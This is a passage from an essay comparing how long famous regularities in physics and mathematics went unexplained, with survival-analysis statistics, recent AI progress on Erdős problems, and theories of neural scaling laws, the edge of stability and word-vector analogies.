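The gap for Planck's law, which gives the brightness of a hot body at each wavelength, lasted either two months or 24 years, depending on which derivation counts. Planck published the formula in October 1900 and a derivation that December, but the derivation treated energy as continuous in one half and as lumps in the other. Satyendra Nath Bose gave the first consistent derivation in 1924. Strictly, a standard that requires Bose's derivation for Planck's law would also put the explanation of Balmer's formula in 1926. The table below uses 1913 for Balmer because many physicists of the time accepted Bohr's theory as an explanation of hydrogen, whereas hardly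 anyone saw Planck's derivation as an explanation of his law.

The Riemann hypothesis is just as hard to classify. If a checked proof is enough, Alpöge and Claude closed the gap after 167 years, but by De Toffoli and Duede's standard it is still open. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

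The table separates borrowed mathematics from *new* mathematics, which people built largely for the problem. The label *not the obstacle* means that the mathematical tools were available but something else was missing.

| Regularity | Found | Explained | Years | Mathematics | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's circles | c. 150 | 1687 | c. 1,540 | New, in a minor role | Newton's laws of motion and gravity |
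| Kepler's laws | 1619 | 1687 | 68 | New, in a minor role | Newton's laws of motion and gravity |
| Free fall | 1638 | 1687 | 49 | New, in a minor role | Newton's laws of motion and gravity |
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1850 | 138 | Not the obstacle | Two laws about heat and work |
| Planetary series | 1749 | 1954 | 205 | New | Kolmogorov's theorem |
| Density of primes | 1792 | 1896 | 104 | New | Zeros of the zeta function |
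| Whole-number atomic weights | 1815 | 1932 | 117 | Not the obstacle | Isotopes, then the neutron |
| Mercury's extra drift | 1859 | 1915 | 56 | Borrowed | General relativity |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 2026 | 167 | Apparently borrowed | A computer-checked proof |
| Periodic table | 1869 | 1925 | 56 | Not the obstacle | Nuclear charge and Pauli's rule |
| Balmer's formula | 1885 | 1913 | 28 | Not the obstacle | The nucleus and Planck's constant |
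| Heaviside's calculus | 1893 | 1916 | 23 | Borrowed | Contour integrals |
| The 1/3 exponent of fluids | 1900 | 1971 | 71 | New, partly borrowed | The renormalization group |
| Planck's law | 1900 | 1924 | 24 | Not the obstacle | Light quanta and a new way to count them |
| Superconductivity | 1911 | 1957 | 46 | Not the obstacle | Quantum mechanics, then paired electrons |
| Dirac's delta function | 1927 | 1945 | 18 | New | Distributions |
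| Feigenbaum's constant | 1975 | 1982 | 7 | Borrowed | Wilson's method and a computer's error bounds |
| Monstrous Moonshine | 1978 | 1992 | 14 | New | Vertex algebras |
| Parisi's formula | 1980 | 2006 | 26 | Not the obstacle | Guerra's gradual change of the model |
| Murmurations (modular forms) | 2022 | 2023 | 1 | Not the obstacle | A trace formula from the 1950s |
| Kleiber's law | 1932 | Disputed | 94 so far | Unknown | Still open |
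| Why the replica method works | 1980 | No | 46 so far | Unknown | Still open |
| Koide's formula | 1981 | No | 45 so far | Unknown | Still open |
| Moonshine for M₂₄ | 2010 | In part | 16 so far | Unknown | Still open |
| Bode's rule | 1766 | Failed in 1846 | None | None | There was no law to explain |

Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869 and used its empty places to predict the properties of undiscovered elements, several of which chemists soon found. The modern table has rows of 2, 8, 18 or 32 elements. In 1925 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. Counting the available states then gives 2n² for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which matches the row lengths.

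### The median, with and without the open cases

The median length of the 20 closed gaps is 52.5 years. The mean is 138, but Ptolemy's circles account for more than half of that. The median does not depend much on disputed dates. If we end Balmer's gap in 1926 and Planck's in 1900, and count the gap for fluids from Guggenheim's curve of 1945, the median falls only to 47.5.

These figures leave out the four regularities that nobody has fully explained. We know only that Koide's gap, for example, will last at least 45 years. Statisticians call such data *right-censored*. The same problem arises in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. Dropping those patients makes the disease look deadlier than it is, because the longest survivors are the most likely to be left out. Counting them as having died on the last day also understates how long patients live. Similarly,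 if we treat the four open gaps as though they closed in 2026, the median drops to 47.5 years, although adding unsolved cases ought to raise it.

The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each open gap only for the years it has lasted so far. At each length where a gap closed, the method calculates the share of gaps lasting at least that long that stayed open. For example, 14 gaps lasted at least 46 years, and one of them, superconductivity, closed at 46, so the share is 13/14. Multiplying all the shares up to a given length gives the fraction of gaps still open after that many years. This fraction is 56 percent after 49 years and 46 percent after 56 years, so the corrected median is 56 years.

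The correction is small because there are only four open cases, and there are so few because people mostly retell the stories of formulas that were eventually explained. Textbooks include Balmer's formula because Bohr explained it, while Kayser and Runge's rival formulas are nearly forgotten. No calculation on the table can remove this *survivorship bias*, because the forgotten cases aren't in it. Bode's rule shows how much the date of counting matters too. An astronomer in 1840 would have listed it as a successful law that had gone unexplained for 74 years.

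### Conjectures that nobody chose for their success

Mathematical conjectures make a better sample, because they often become famous before anyone settles them. In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the history of 18 solved problems to estimate, in New Scientist, about a 50 percent chance that the P versus NP problem would be settled by 2024. That problem asks whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Readers objected that the method left out unsolved problems.

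Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, therefore included open problems. They found exact dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. Most of the data fitted a simple model in which every open conjecture has about a 1 percent chance of being settled in any given year, however old it is. Under that model, the average wait is 100 years and the median is 69. Allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, they put the chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024 at 41 percent. It was still unsolved when 2024 ended, but that is little evidence for or against either estimate.

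Their model also shows how misleading solved problems can be on their own. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, so most conjectures are young, and mathematicians can only have solved a young one quickly. Among solved conjectures, the share with a wait of τ years is proportional to

e^(−0.02τ) · e^(−0.01τ) = e^(−0.03τ)

The first factor comes from the growth in new conjectures, and the second from the 1 percent chance of a solution. Solved conjectures then have an average wait of 1/0.03, or about 33 years, although the true average is 100 years. A collection of solved cases from the history of physics could understate the average wait by a similar proportion.

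Hisano and Sornette doubted that the data allow a meaningful conclusion. The number of mathematicians has grown enormously, and the list probably omits many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few decades, which would make the true wait shorter. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, applied the Kaplan–Meier method to a similar Wikipedia list and found that half of the conjectures were still open after 117 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and that especially hard problems become famous for their difficulty.

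It is also unclear whether mathematicians were solving problems at a rising rate before AI. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from statement to proof. They took this as a sign that knowledge grows at a steady pace. But their sample again contains only solved problems, and a year in which mathematicians proved several very old conjectures would look slow.

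The rate certainly changed in 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs an online database of Erdős problems, chose them in August from those still open, looking for the hardest and most interesting. By 29 October mathematicians and AI systems had settled 17 of them, many in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. At 1 percent a year, the chance of even one solution in three months would have been about one in six. In May, a Google DeepMind team had announced that its best agent could solve 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports.

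Bloom's full database is a less reliable measure. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 576 of 1,221 problems as resolved on 17 October 2026, or 47.2 percent, up from 35.5 percent at the first snapshot. Some of the rise comes from finding old solutions to problems listed as open. In January another DeepMind-led team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more. According to Quanta Magazine, an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, posted an AI proof of problem 333 on Christmas morning, and a few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977.

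A past gap of 50 or 100 years is therefore poor evidence about how long today's open mathematical problems will last. The past may be a better guide for physical regularities, since someone may first have to build an instrument or discover a particle.

### How often was mathematics missing?

New mathematics helped close eight of the 20 gaps, and borrowed mathematics helped close four. Mathematics was not the obstacle in the other eight.

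The eight include Ptolemy's circles, Kepler's laws and free fall, where the physics mattered more than Newton's theory of limits. They also include the planetary series, the primes, the delta function and Moonshine, which were problems within mathematics. Of the 11 physical regularities that people have explained, only the critical exponent of fluids had gone unexplained mainly because the mathematics was missing, and Wilson took part of that mathematics from particle physics. Eleven famous cases are a small sample, but they don't support the idea that when a physical formula is unexplained, the reason is usually missing mathematics.

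Superconductivity is a more typical example of what kept a gap open. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all electrical resistance near 4 kelvin. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (2010) lists Einstein, Bohr, Landau, Heisenberg, Born and Feynman among those who tried and failed to explain this. With hindsight, it calls the task hopeless before the quantum mechanics of 1925 and 1926. *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* similarly notes that Einstein was thinking about the problem before physicists had the concept of a quantum wave function. The gap lasted 46 years, until 1957, and for about the last 31 of them the general theory was already in place. Experiments in 1950 showed that the temperature at which resistance vanishes depends on the mass of the metal's atoms, which suggested that vibrations of the atoms were involved. In 1957 John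 Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how such vibrations can bind electrons into pairs that move without resistance.

### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a mine near Dudley in England. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The engine turned at most about 1 percent of the coal's heat into work. John Smeaton improved the design by testing one change at a time. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, so the cylinder no longer had to cool and reheat at every stroke. None of the three men knew how efficient an engine could become.

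The French engineer Sadi Carnot took up that question in 1824. He imagined an ideal engine that can run in either direction. It takes heat from a hot body, passes heat to a cold one and does work. When run backwards, it uses the same amount of work to put the heat back. An engine that got more work out of the same heat could drive the ideal engine backwards and have work left over. Carnot thought of heat as an indestructible fluid, so he reasoned that the two engines together would return all the heat to the hot body and produce work out of nothing. He concluded that no engine can get more work from the same heat than the ideal one, whatever vapour it uses.

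His reason was wrong. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that work and heat turn into each other, so an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius kept Carnot's conclusion and replaced the reason. If heat turns into work, a better engine could drive the ideal one backwards with no work left over, and the only result would be that heat had moved from the cold body to the hot one. That never happens by itself. With temperatures on William Thomson's absolute scale, the limit is

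work/heat taken in ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot

For steam at 373 kelvin and cooling water at 293, the limit on efficiency is 21 percent. Newcomen's engine was far below that, and later engineers could see from the formula that hotter steam would raise the limit.

The theory also led to new predictions, even in Carnot's faulty version. In 1849 James Thomson used Carnot's argument to calculate that pressure lowers the melting point of ice by 0.0075 °C per atmosphere. His brother William then measured a drop of almost exactly that size.

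The gap between the steam engine and thermodynamics lasted 138 years, or 112 if we count Carnot's book as the start of the theory. Clausius needed only ordinary calculus. Engineers had been improving particular machines, and thermodynamics began when Carnot asked what limits every possible engine. Simon and colleagues note that the theory went on to explain far more than engines, and they cite the airplane as another machine that came before its theory.

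### Geometry from the shelf

General relativity is the best-known case of borrowed mathematics. By August 1912, when Einstein moved to Zurich, he was convinced that gravity is not an ordinary force but a property of the geometry of space and time. In such a geometry the distance ds between neighbouring points follows from

ds² = Σ g_μν dx_μ dx_ν

where the dx are small differences in the four coordinates and g_μν stands for ten numbers that can change from point to point. Einstein needed equations that determine those ten numbers from the matter present.

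The numbers g_μν can vary for no physical reason. On a flat sheet of paper with polar coordinates, ds² = dr² + r²dφ², and the coefficient r² changes from place to place although the paper is not curved. Einstein wanted a quantity, built from the g_μν and their derivatives, that distinguishes real curvature from variation caused by the choice of coordinates.

Einstein asked his old friend Marcel Grossmann, by then a professor of mathematics in Zurich, for help. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) quotes a fellow student's memory of his words: "Grossmann, you must help me, otherwise I'll go crazy!" *Genesis of general relativity* (2012) quotes a recollection that Grossmann came back the next day and said that such a geometry existed. Bernhard Riemann had introduced it in a lecture in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published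 a full set of rules for calculating with it in 1901. Riemann's measure of curvature, now called the Riemann tensor, is zero everywhere exactly when the space is flat. The tensor appears in Einstein's notebook next to Grossmann's name.

The 1901 paper did not contain everything Grossmann needed. Ten unknown numbers required ten equations, but in four dimensions the Riemann tensor has 20 independent components. Grossmann reduced it to ten by summing over a pair of its indices, which gives the *Ricci tensor*. *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013) points out that this tensor is not in the 1901 paper. Ricci had published it in 1904, and Grossmann may have reinvented it.

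Einstein had the right mathematics for general relativity three years before he had the final theory. *Einstein's 1912-1913 struggles with Gravitation Theory* (2012) dates the notebook page with the Riemann tensor to around the middle of August 1912. Over the next few pages Einstein tried equations based on the Ricci tensor and then rejected them. One of his requirements was that the equations turn into Newton's law when gravity is weak, and the Ricci tensor contained extra terms that he and Grossmann thought should vanish in that case. This mistaken expectation caused much of the delay. Einstein returned to these equations only on 4 November 1915. Later that month he had the final theory, which gave Mercury's unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds a century.

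### Strategies that worked, and where they failed

The people who closed these gaps used a small number of strategies again and again. Most of the strategies also misled someone.

| Strategy | Where it helped | Where it misled or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the simplest instance | Bohr's hydrogen atom, Onsager's flat magnet | Ising's chain, which made him think that no such model is magnetic |
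| Measure better | Brahe's positions for Mars, isotope masses in superconductors | Chlorine, which stayed at 35.5 however carefully chemists weighed it |
| Join two separate regularities | Newton's stone and Moon, Planck's law, Moonshine | The proton's mass and 6π⁵ |
| Pursue a small misfit | Kepler's eight arcminutes, Fowler's 4.0016 | Koide's correction term for the tau |
| Take a limit | Bohr's very large orbits, Wilson's four dimensions | The negative entropy of the 1975 spin-glass solution |
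| Compute and look | Gauss's primes, Feigenbaum's ratio, murmurations | Bode's rule, and the belief that Li(x) always exceeds π(x) |
| Import a formalism | Riemann's geometry, matrices, Wilson's method in Feigenbaum's hands | Leibniz's calculus applied to a swirling fluid |

Planck's law is an unusually pure example of joining two regularities. In 1900 physicists had one formula that worked for short wavelengths, due to Wilhelm Wien, and new infrared measurements that it did not fit. Planck compared the two through the entropy S of a tiny oscillator with average energy U, using the rule dS/dU = 1/T. In modern symbols, Wien's formula and the infrared data give

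d²S/dU² = −k/(hνU)  and  d²S/dU² = −k/U²

where ν is the frequency and k and h are constants. Wien's case applies when U is much smaller than hν, and the infrared case when it is much larger. Planck wrote down a simple expression that agrees with both:

d²S/dU² = −k/(U(U + hν))

Integrating once and solving for U gives

U = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

This is the core of Planck's law, and it fitted the measurements at every wavelength. Planck did not yet have a physical reason for adding the two denominators. He found one, the lumps of energy hν, only when he tried to derive the law.

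A small discrepancy between theory and observation can be a clue that something is missing, but it doesn't show what kind of thing. Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from slight deviations in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 he found a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and again proposed an unseen planet, this time closer to the Sun than Mercury. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

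Borrowing a formalism from another field has become easier to try, because AI models are trained on work from every branch of mathematics. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory. Quanta Magazine reported that nobody had successfully applied those tools to the problem before. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

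### What historians object to

Many historians distrust tables like these. In 1931 Herbert Butterfield coined the term "Whig history" for accounts that judge the past by how far it had advanced towards the present. A column headed "Explained" can lead readers into that mistake, because it implies that everyone before the final date was working on a problem that we can state only because we know the solution.

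In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn noted that Newton credited Galileo with discovering that a constant force of gravity makes bodies fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the pattern, but he had not described it as the effect of a force. Both the question about force and its answer were Newton's. If Galileo was not looking for a force, it is misleading to say that his law of free fall "waited" 49 years for Newton's explanation.

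The rows are also not independent. Newton closed three gaps with one book, and quantum mechanics helped close several others. Treating Newton's three as a single gap of 68 years changes the median only from 52.5 to 51, but leaves even fewer separate events to draw conclusions from.

A start date also makes the boundary between practice and theory look clearer than it is. Some of the science behind Newcomen's engine, the usual example of technology without science, came before the engine. In the 1600s Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke showed that the atmosphere has weight and can push a piston into a vacuum. In 1690 Denis Papin raised a piston with steam and let the atmosphere drive it down again. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. Educated people in 1712 could explain why the piston went down, but nobody could say how much work a given fire could do.

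## Which regularities of neural networks have already been explained?

Unlike Newcomen, companies that train language models can use scaling laws to predict roughly how much a larger model or more text will help, but nobody knows why those laws hold. Researchers have got further in explaining three other regularities.

| Regularity | Found | Explained | Mathematics | Reach towards large language models |
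|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | 2017 | No agreed explanation | Borrowed, in every main proposal | Measured on language models of many sizes |
| Edge of stability | 2021 | 2022 to 2025, in part | Borrowed | Theory covers training on all the data at once |
| Word analogies | 2013 | 2014 in part, 2025 more fully | Borrowed | Theory covers one fixed vector per word |
| Modular addition | 2022 | 2023 | Borrowed | One simple task in very small networks |

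These gaps are short beside the historical median of about 50 years, but modern neural networks are too recent to have produced long ones.

### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually came next. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four areas the error followed a power law. Earlier theories had mostly predicted exponents of 1/2 or 1, but the measured ones were between 0.07 and 0.35. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without changing its exponent.

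Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a transformer with N weights and plenty of data has a loss of

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. The exponent was 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for the amount of computation. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 percent, so halving it would take roughly 9,000 times as many weights.

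The formula can't hold for ever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Hoffmann and colleagues got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, several times Kaplan's exponents. E accounts for at least part of the difference. If L = E + R and only R shrinks as N^(−α), then plotting L against N on logarithmic axes gives an apparent exponent of αR/L, which is smaller than α. With Hoffmann's constants and unlimited data, the apparent exponent would be about 0.11 at 100 million weights and 0.06 at a billion, on either side of Kaplan's 0.076. As with Rydberg's reciprocals, the number theorists have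 to explain depends on what is plotted, in this case L or R.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and had learned from 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their results that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better with the same amount of computation. They trained one, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

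Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues have since revised the fitted numbers. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they read the data points off a published graph and refitted the formula, which gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early and had produced error margins so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, including a floor of 1.82 in each. The practical advice still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that it is robust.

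Even the form of the law is unsettled. Adding separate terms for N and D implies that a large model gains exactly as much from extra text as a small one does. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefits of a larger model and more text reinforce each other, and that the usual formula goes wrong when a model is very large or very small for its amount of data. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power made predictions 1.5 to 3 times as accurate, but the new formula was still off by 0.3 to 0.9 percent in most tests. Balmer's formula was more than 100 times as accurate, so Bohr knew much more precisely what he had to derive.

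### Where might the exponents come from?

In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation. Suppose that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface and the network has to learn a smooth function from D examples. Neighbouring examples are then about D^(−1/d) apart. Joining them with straight segments gives an error proportional to the square of that spacing, so a squared-error loss falls as D^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.095 would mean that d is about 42. But d is hard to measure independently for text, and without such a measurement one can choose d to fit any exponent.

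Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Let the k-th most common skill come up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first n skills still gets the rarer ones wrong, so its remaining loss is proportional to

Σ_{k>n} k^(−(1+α)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

If each skill takes the same number of weights, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of weights, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). Each skill also has to appear often enough in the training text for the model to learn it, so n grows with the amount of text, D, as D^(1/(1+α)). The exponent for data should therefore be α/(1 + α).

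This relation gives a data exponent of 0.25 from Hoffmann's α, not far from the published 0.28. With the corrected α it gives 0.26, but the corrected data exponent is 0.37, with an uncertainty of about 0.02. The fitting mistake had made the simple version of this theory look more accurate than it was.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated an exponent from measurements of text. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, with a strength that falls as n^(−κ). In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore use context only up to a distance n*, where

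n*^(−κ) = P^(−1/2), so n* = P^(1/(2κ))

Knowing the previous n tokens also reduces the uncertainty about the next one. The part of that uncertainty that a longer context could still remove falls as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives

L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and κ is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models from scratch on both collections and, without adjusting anything to make the losses fit, found that they fell at rates consistent with the predictions.

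Two things limit this success. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because almost every long run of words is unique, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Different network designs gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the network. Also, the useful context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens long. The theory may not hold for commercial models, which learn from trillions of tokens and can take in contexts of 100,000 or more.

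### One-third, whatever the text?

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. Their explanation for training time rests on the *softmax*, the step that turns scores s_i into probabilities proportional to e^(b·s_i). A larger b gives the highest score a larger share of the probability.

Suppose that the highest score always belongs to the right answer, and that the model only has to learn to be confident. Most of its remaining loss then comes from close calls, where the top two scores differ by less than about 1/b. If small differences are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of close calls is proportional to 1/b, so L = c/b for some constant c. Gradient descent increases b at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss:

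db/dτ = −dL/db = c/b²

where τ is training time weighted by step size. The solution is b³ = 3cτ, and therefore L ∝ τ^(−1/3). If every training step uses fresh text, the amount of data grows with τ and has the same exponent.

For model size, Liu and Gore start from *superposition*, the finding that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap. Two random directions in an m-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. Errors from ℓ similar layers partly cancel, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ weights. If m and ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both losses fall as N^(−1/3).

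The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are both within two standard errors of 1/3. On this view, the choice of text changes A and B but not α and β, much as xenon and a magnet share critical exponents but not critical temperatures. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, looked for the softmax mechanism in two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. The losses fell with exponents close to 1/3. A transformer uses a softmax at its output and another in each *attention head*, which determines how much each word draws on the others. In some attention heads, the scores grew as τ^(1/3), as required by the theory. The output scores did not, although an earlier 2026 paper by Liu and others had identified the output softmax as the cause. Liu, Kangaslahti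 and Gore also trained a small model to copy another model's raw output scores, which bypasses the output softmax. The loss still had a one-third tail, so the output softmax can't be the only cause.

An exponent of 0.14 for Wikipedia and one of 1/3 for all text can't both be generally true. Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta's data analysis leaves out the floor E, which would make the measured exponents too small. Liu and Gore suggest as a compromise that the text's statistics set the exponent early in training and the softmax sets it later. One could test this by training models for a long time on texts with clearly different values of γ/(2κ). If the exponents still differ late in training, the universal account is wrong.

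Simon and colleagues judged in April 2026 that no framework could robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, and later work has not changed that. In September, Liu and colleagues still described the origin of the laws as debated. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (October 2026), Enoch and Dohmatob derived exact laws for a toy model that predicts each word only from the word before it, and wrote that explanations from first principles "remain limited even in simple settings".

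The gap has lasted nine years so far, and missing mathematics doesn't seem to be the reason. The main proposals need only sums of powers, overlaps of random vectors and a differential equation that a student could solve. Theorists disagree about which features of text and training matter, and about how accurate the measured exponents are.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can overshoot. Take a loss with a single weight x,

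L = ½hx²

where h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so a step of size η gives

x_new = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If h is 18, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps from side to side while it shrinks. If h is 22, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after ten steps x is about six times as far from the minimum as when it started. A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature, called the *sharpness*, determines whether training is stable.

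This calculation suggests keeping the sharpness below 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks while training them on all the examples at every step. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed there or just above. With a smaller step size, it levelled off at a correspondingly higher value. On a quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged once the sharpness passed 2/η. In the networks, the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the *edge of stability*.

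The reason is that a real loss isn't quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out the consequences in 2022. A toy version treats h as a second weight:

L = ½hx² − ch

The term −ch, with c positive, stands in for whatever makes the sharpness of real networks rise. Gradient descent now changes h as well:

h_new = h + η(c − ½x²)

While x is tiny, the curvature h rises by ηc at each step, where η is the learning rate. When h passes 2/η, x flips sign at every step and grows in magnitude. Once x² exceeds 2c, h begins to fall, and when h drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks. The curvature therefore keeps returning to 2/η, although nobody set it to that value. For real networks, Damian and colleagues derived the same feedback from the third derivatives of the loss.

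In 2025 Cohen and colleagues averaged out the oscillations of the weights during training. The averaged weights follow a smooth path downhill on the loss plus a penalty for sharpness. Astronomers have long used a similar method, averaging over a planet's revolutions to find the slow drift of its orbit. Simon and colleagues report that the averaged path closely matches the measured course of training in realistic networks, for several training methods.

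This explanation does well on the tests of derivation, limits and new predictions. It came one year after the discovery if we date it from Damian's theory, or four years after if we date it from the averaged path. All of the mathematics already existed, and the threshold was in textbooks.

The averaged-path theory still doesn't explain why the sharpness rises, which the toy loss assumes. Mathematicians have proved that it rises in networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, but nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The theory also covers only training on the full data set, while engineers train large language models on small random batches of text. It is also unclear why lower sharpness sometimes goes with better performance on new data.

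### King, man, woman and queen

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained simple networks to predict words from their neighbours in a text. Each word ended up with a vector, typically a few hundred numbers long. They found that

king − man + woman ≈ queen

in the sense that queen's vector was the closest to the result. The same arithmetic worked for many capital cities and verb tenses, though nobody had trained the networks to do it. The test ignores the three words in the question, and without that rule the closest word is often "king" itself.

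Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg explained in 2014 what Mikolov's best-known program, word2vec, computes. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the program also draws k random pairs, and it learns to tell them apart using the dot product x of the two words' vectors. It treats e^x as the odds that a pair is real. Let P(i,j) be the share of real pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i)P(j) the share expected by chance. The correct odds are P(i,j)/(k·P(i)P(j)), so training pushes x towards

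x = log[P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j))] − log k

Linguists already used this logarithm to measure how strongly two words go together. The network was finding low-dimensional vectors whose dot products approximate a large table of co-occurrences. Carl Eckart and Gale Young had solved a closely related problem in 1936.

That result says what the vectors encode, but the table would have to have a special structure for king − man to equal queen − woman. Daniel Korchinski and colleagues proposed such a structure in 2025. They treated each word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, each of which affects co-occurrence independently. In a version with only two attributes, let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let g be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. Suppose that

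P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)) = (1 + s·r_i·r_j)(1 + t·g_i·g_j)

where s and t are numbers between 0 and 1. Words with the same attributes then occur together more often. Multiplying out the brackets shows that four numbers per word reproduce the table exactly:

(1, √s·r, √t·g, √(st)·r·g)

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1 | √s | √t | √(st) |
| Man | 1 | −√s | √t | −√(st) |
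| Woman | 1 | −√s | −√t | √(st) |
| Queen | 1 | √s | −√t | −√(st) |
| King − man + woman | 1 | √s | −√t | 3√(st) |

The last two rows differ only in the product column. Since s and t are less than 1, that column has the smallest numbers, so a network limited to three dimensions drops it, and the analogy becomes exact. Word2vec takes logarithms, which turns the product of the two brackets into a sum, so the product column never appears.

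The full model explains several facts that had puzzled researchers. Analogies appear first in the largest components of the table, and they work better when the table uses logarithms. They still work after every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as king with queen, is removed, because thousands of other words carry information about royalty and gender. Korchinski and colleagues checked the model against word counts from Wikipedia.

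In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues explained the training process by showing that a close approximation to word2vec learns the components one at a time, largest first. Anyone with the co-occurrence table can therefore calculate the final vectors without training a network. In 2026 they extended the approach to other shapes, such as the circle of twelve months that researchers had already seen inside large language models. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so the main components of their co-occurrence table are sines and cosines, which place the months on a circle.

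The gap between discovery and explanation was one year if Levy and Goldberg's result counts as the explanation, and 12 years if the explanation has to cover the analogies themselves. Factoring tables of numbers was old mathematics, and the new part was a simple hypothesis about language. The theory doesn't yet cover much of what language models do with words. Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution, whereas a transformer's activations for a word change with the sentence around it.

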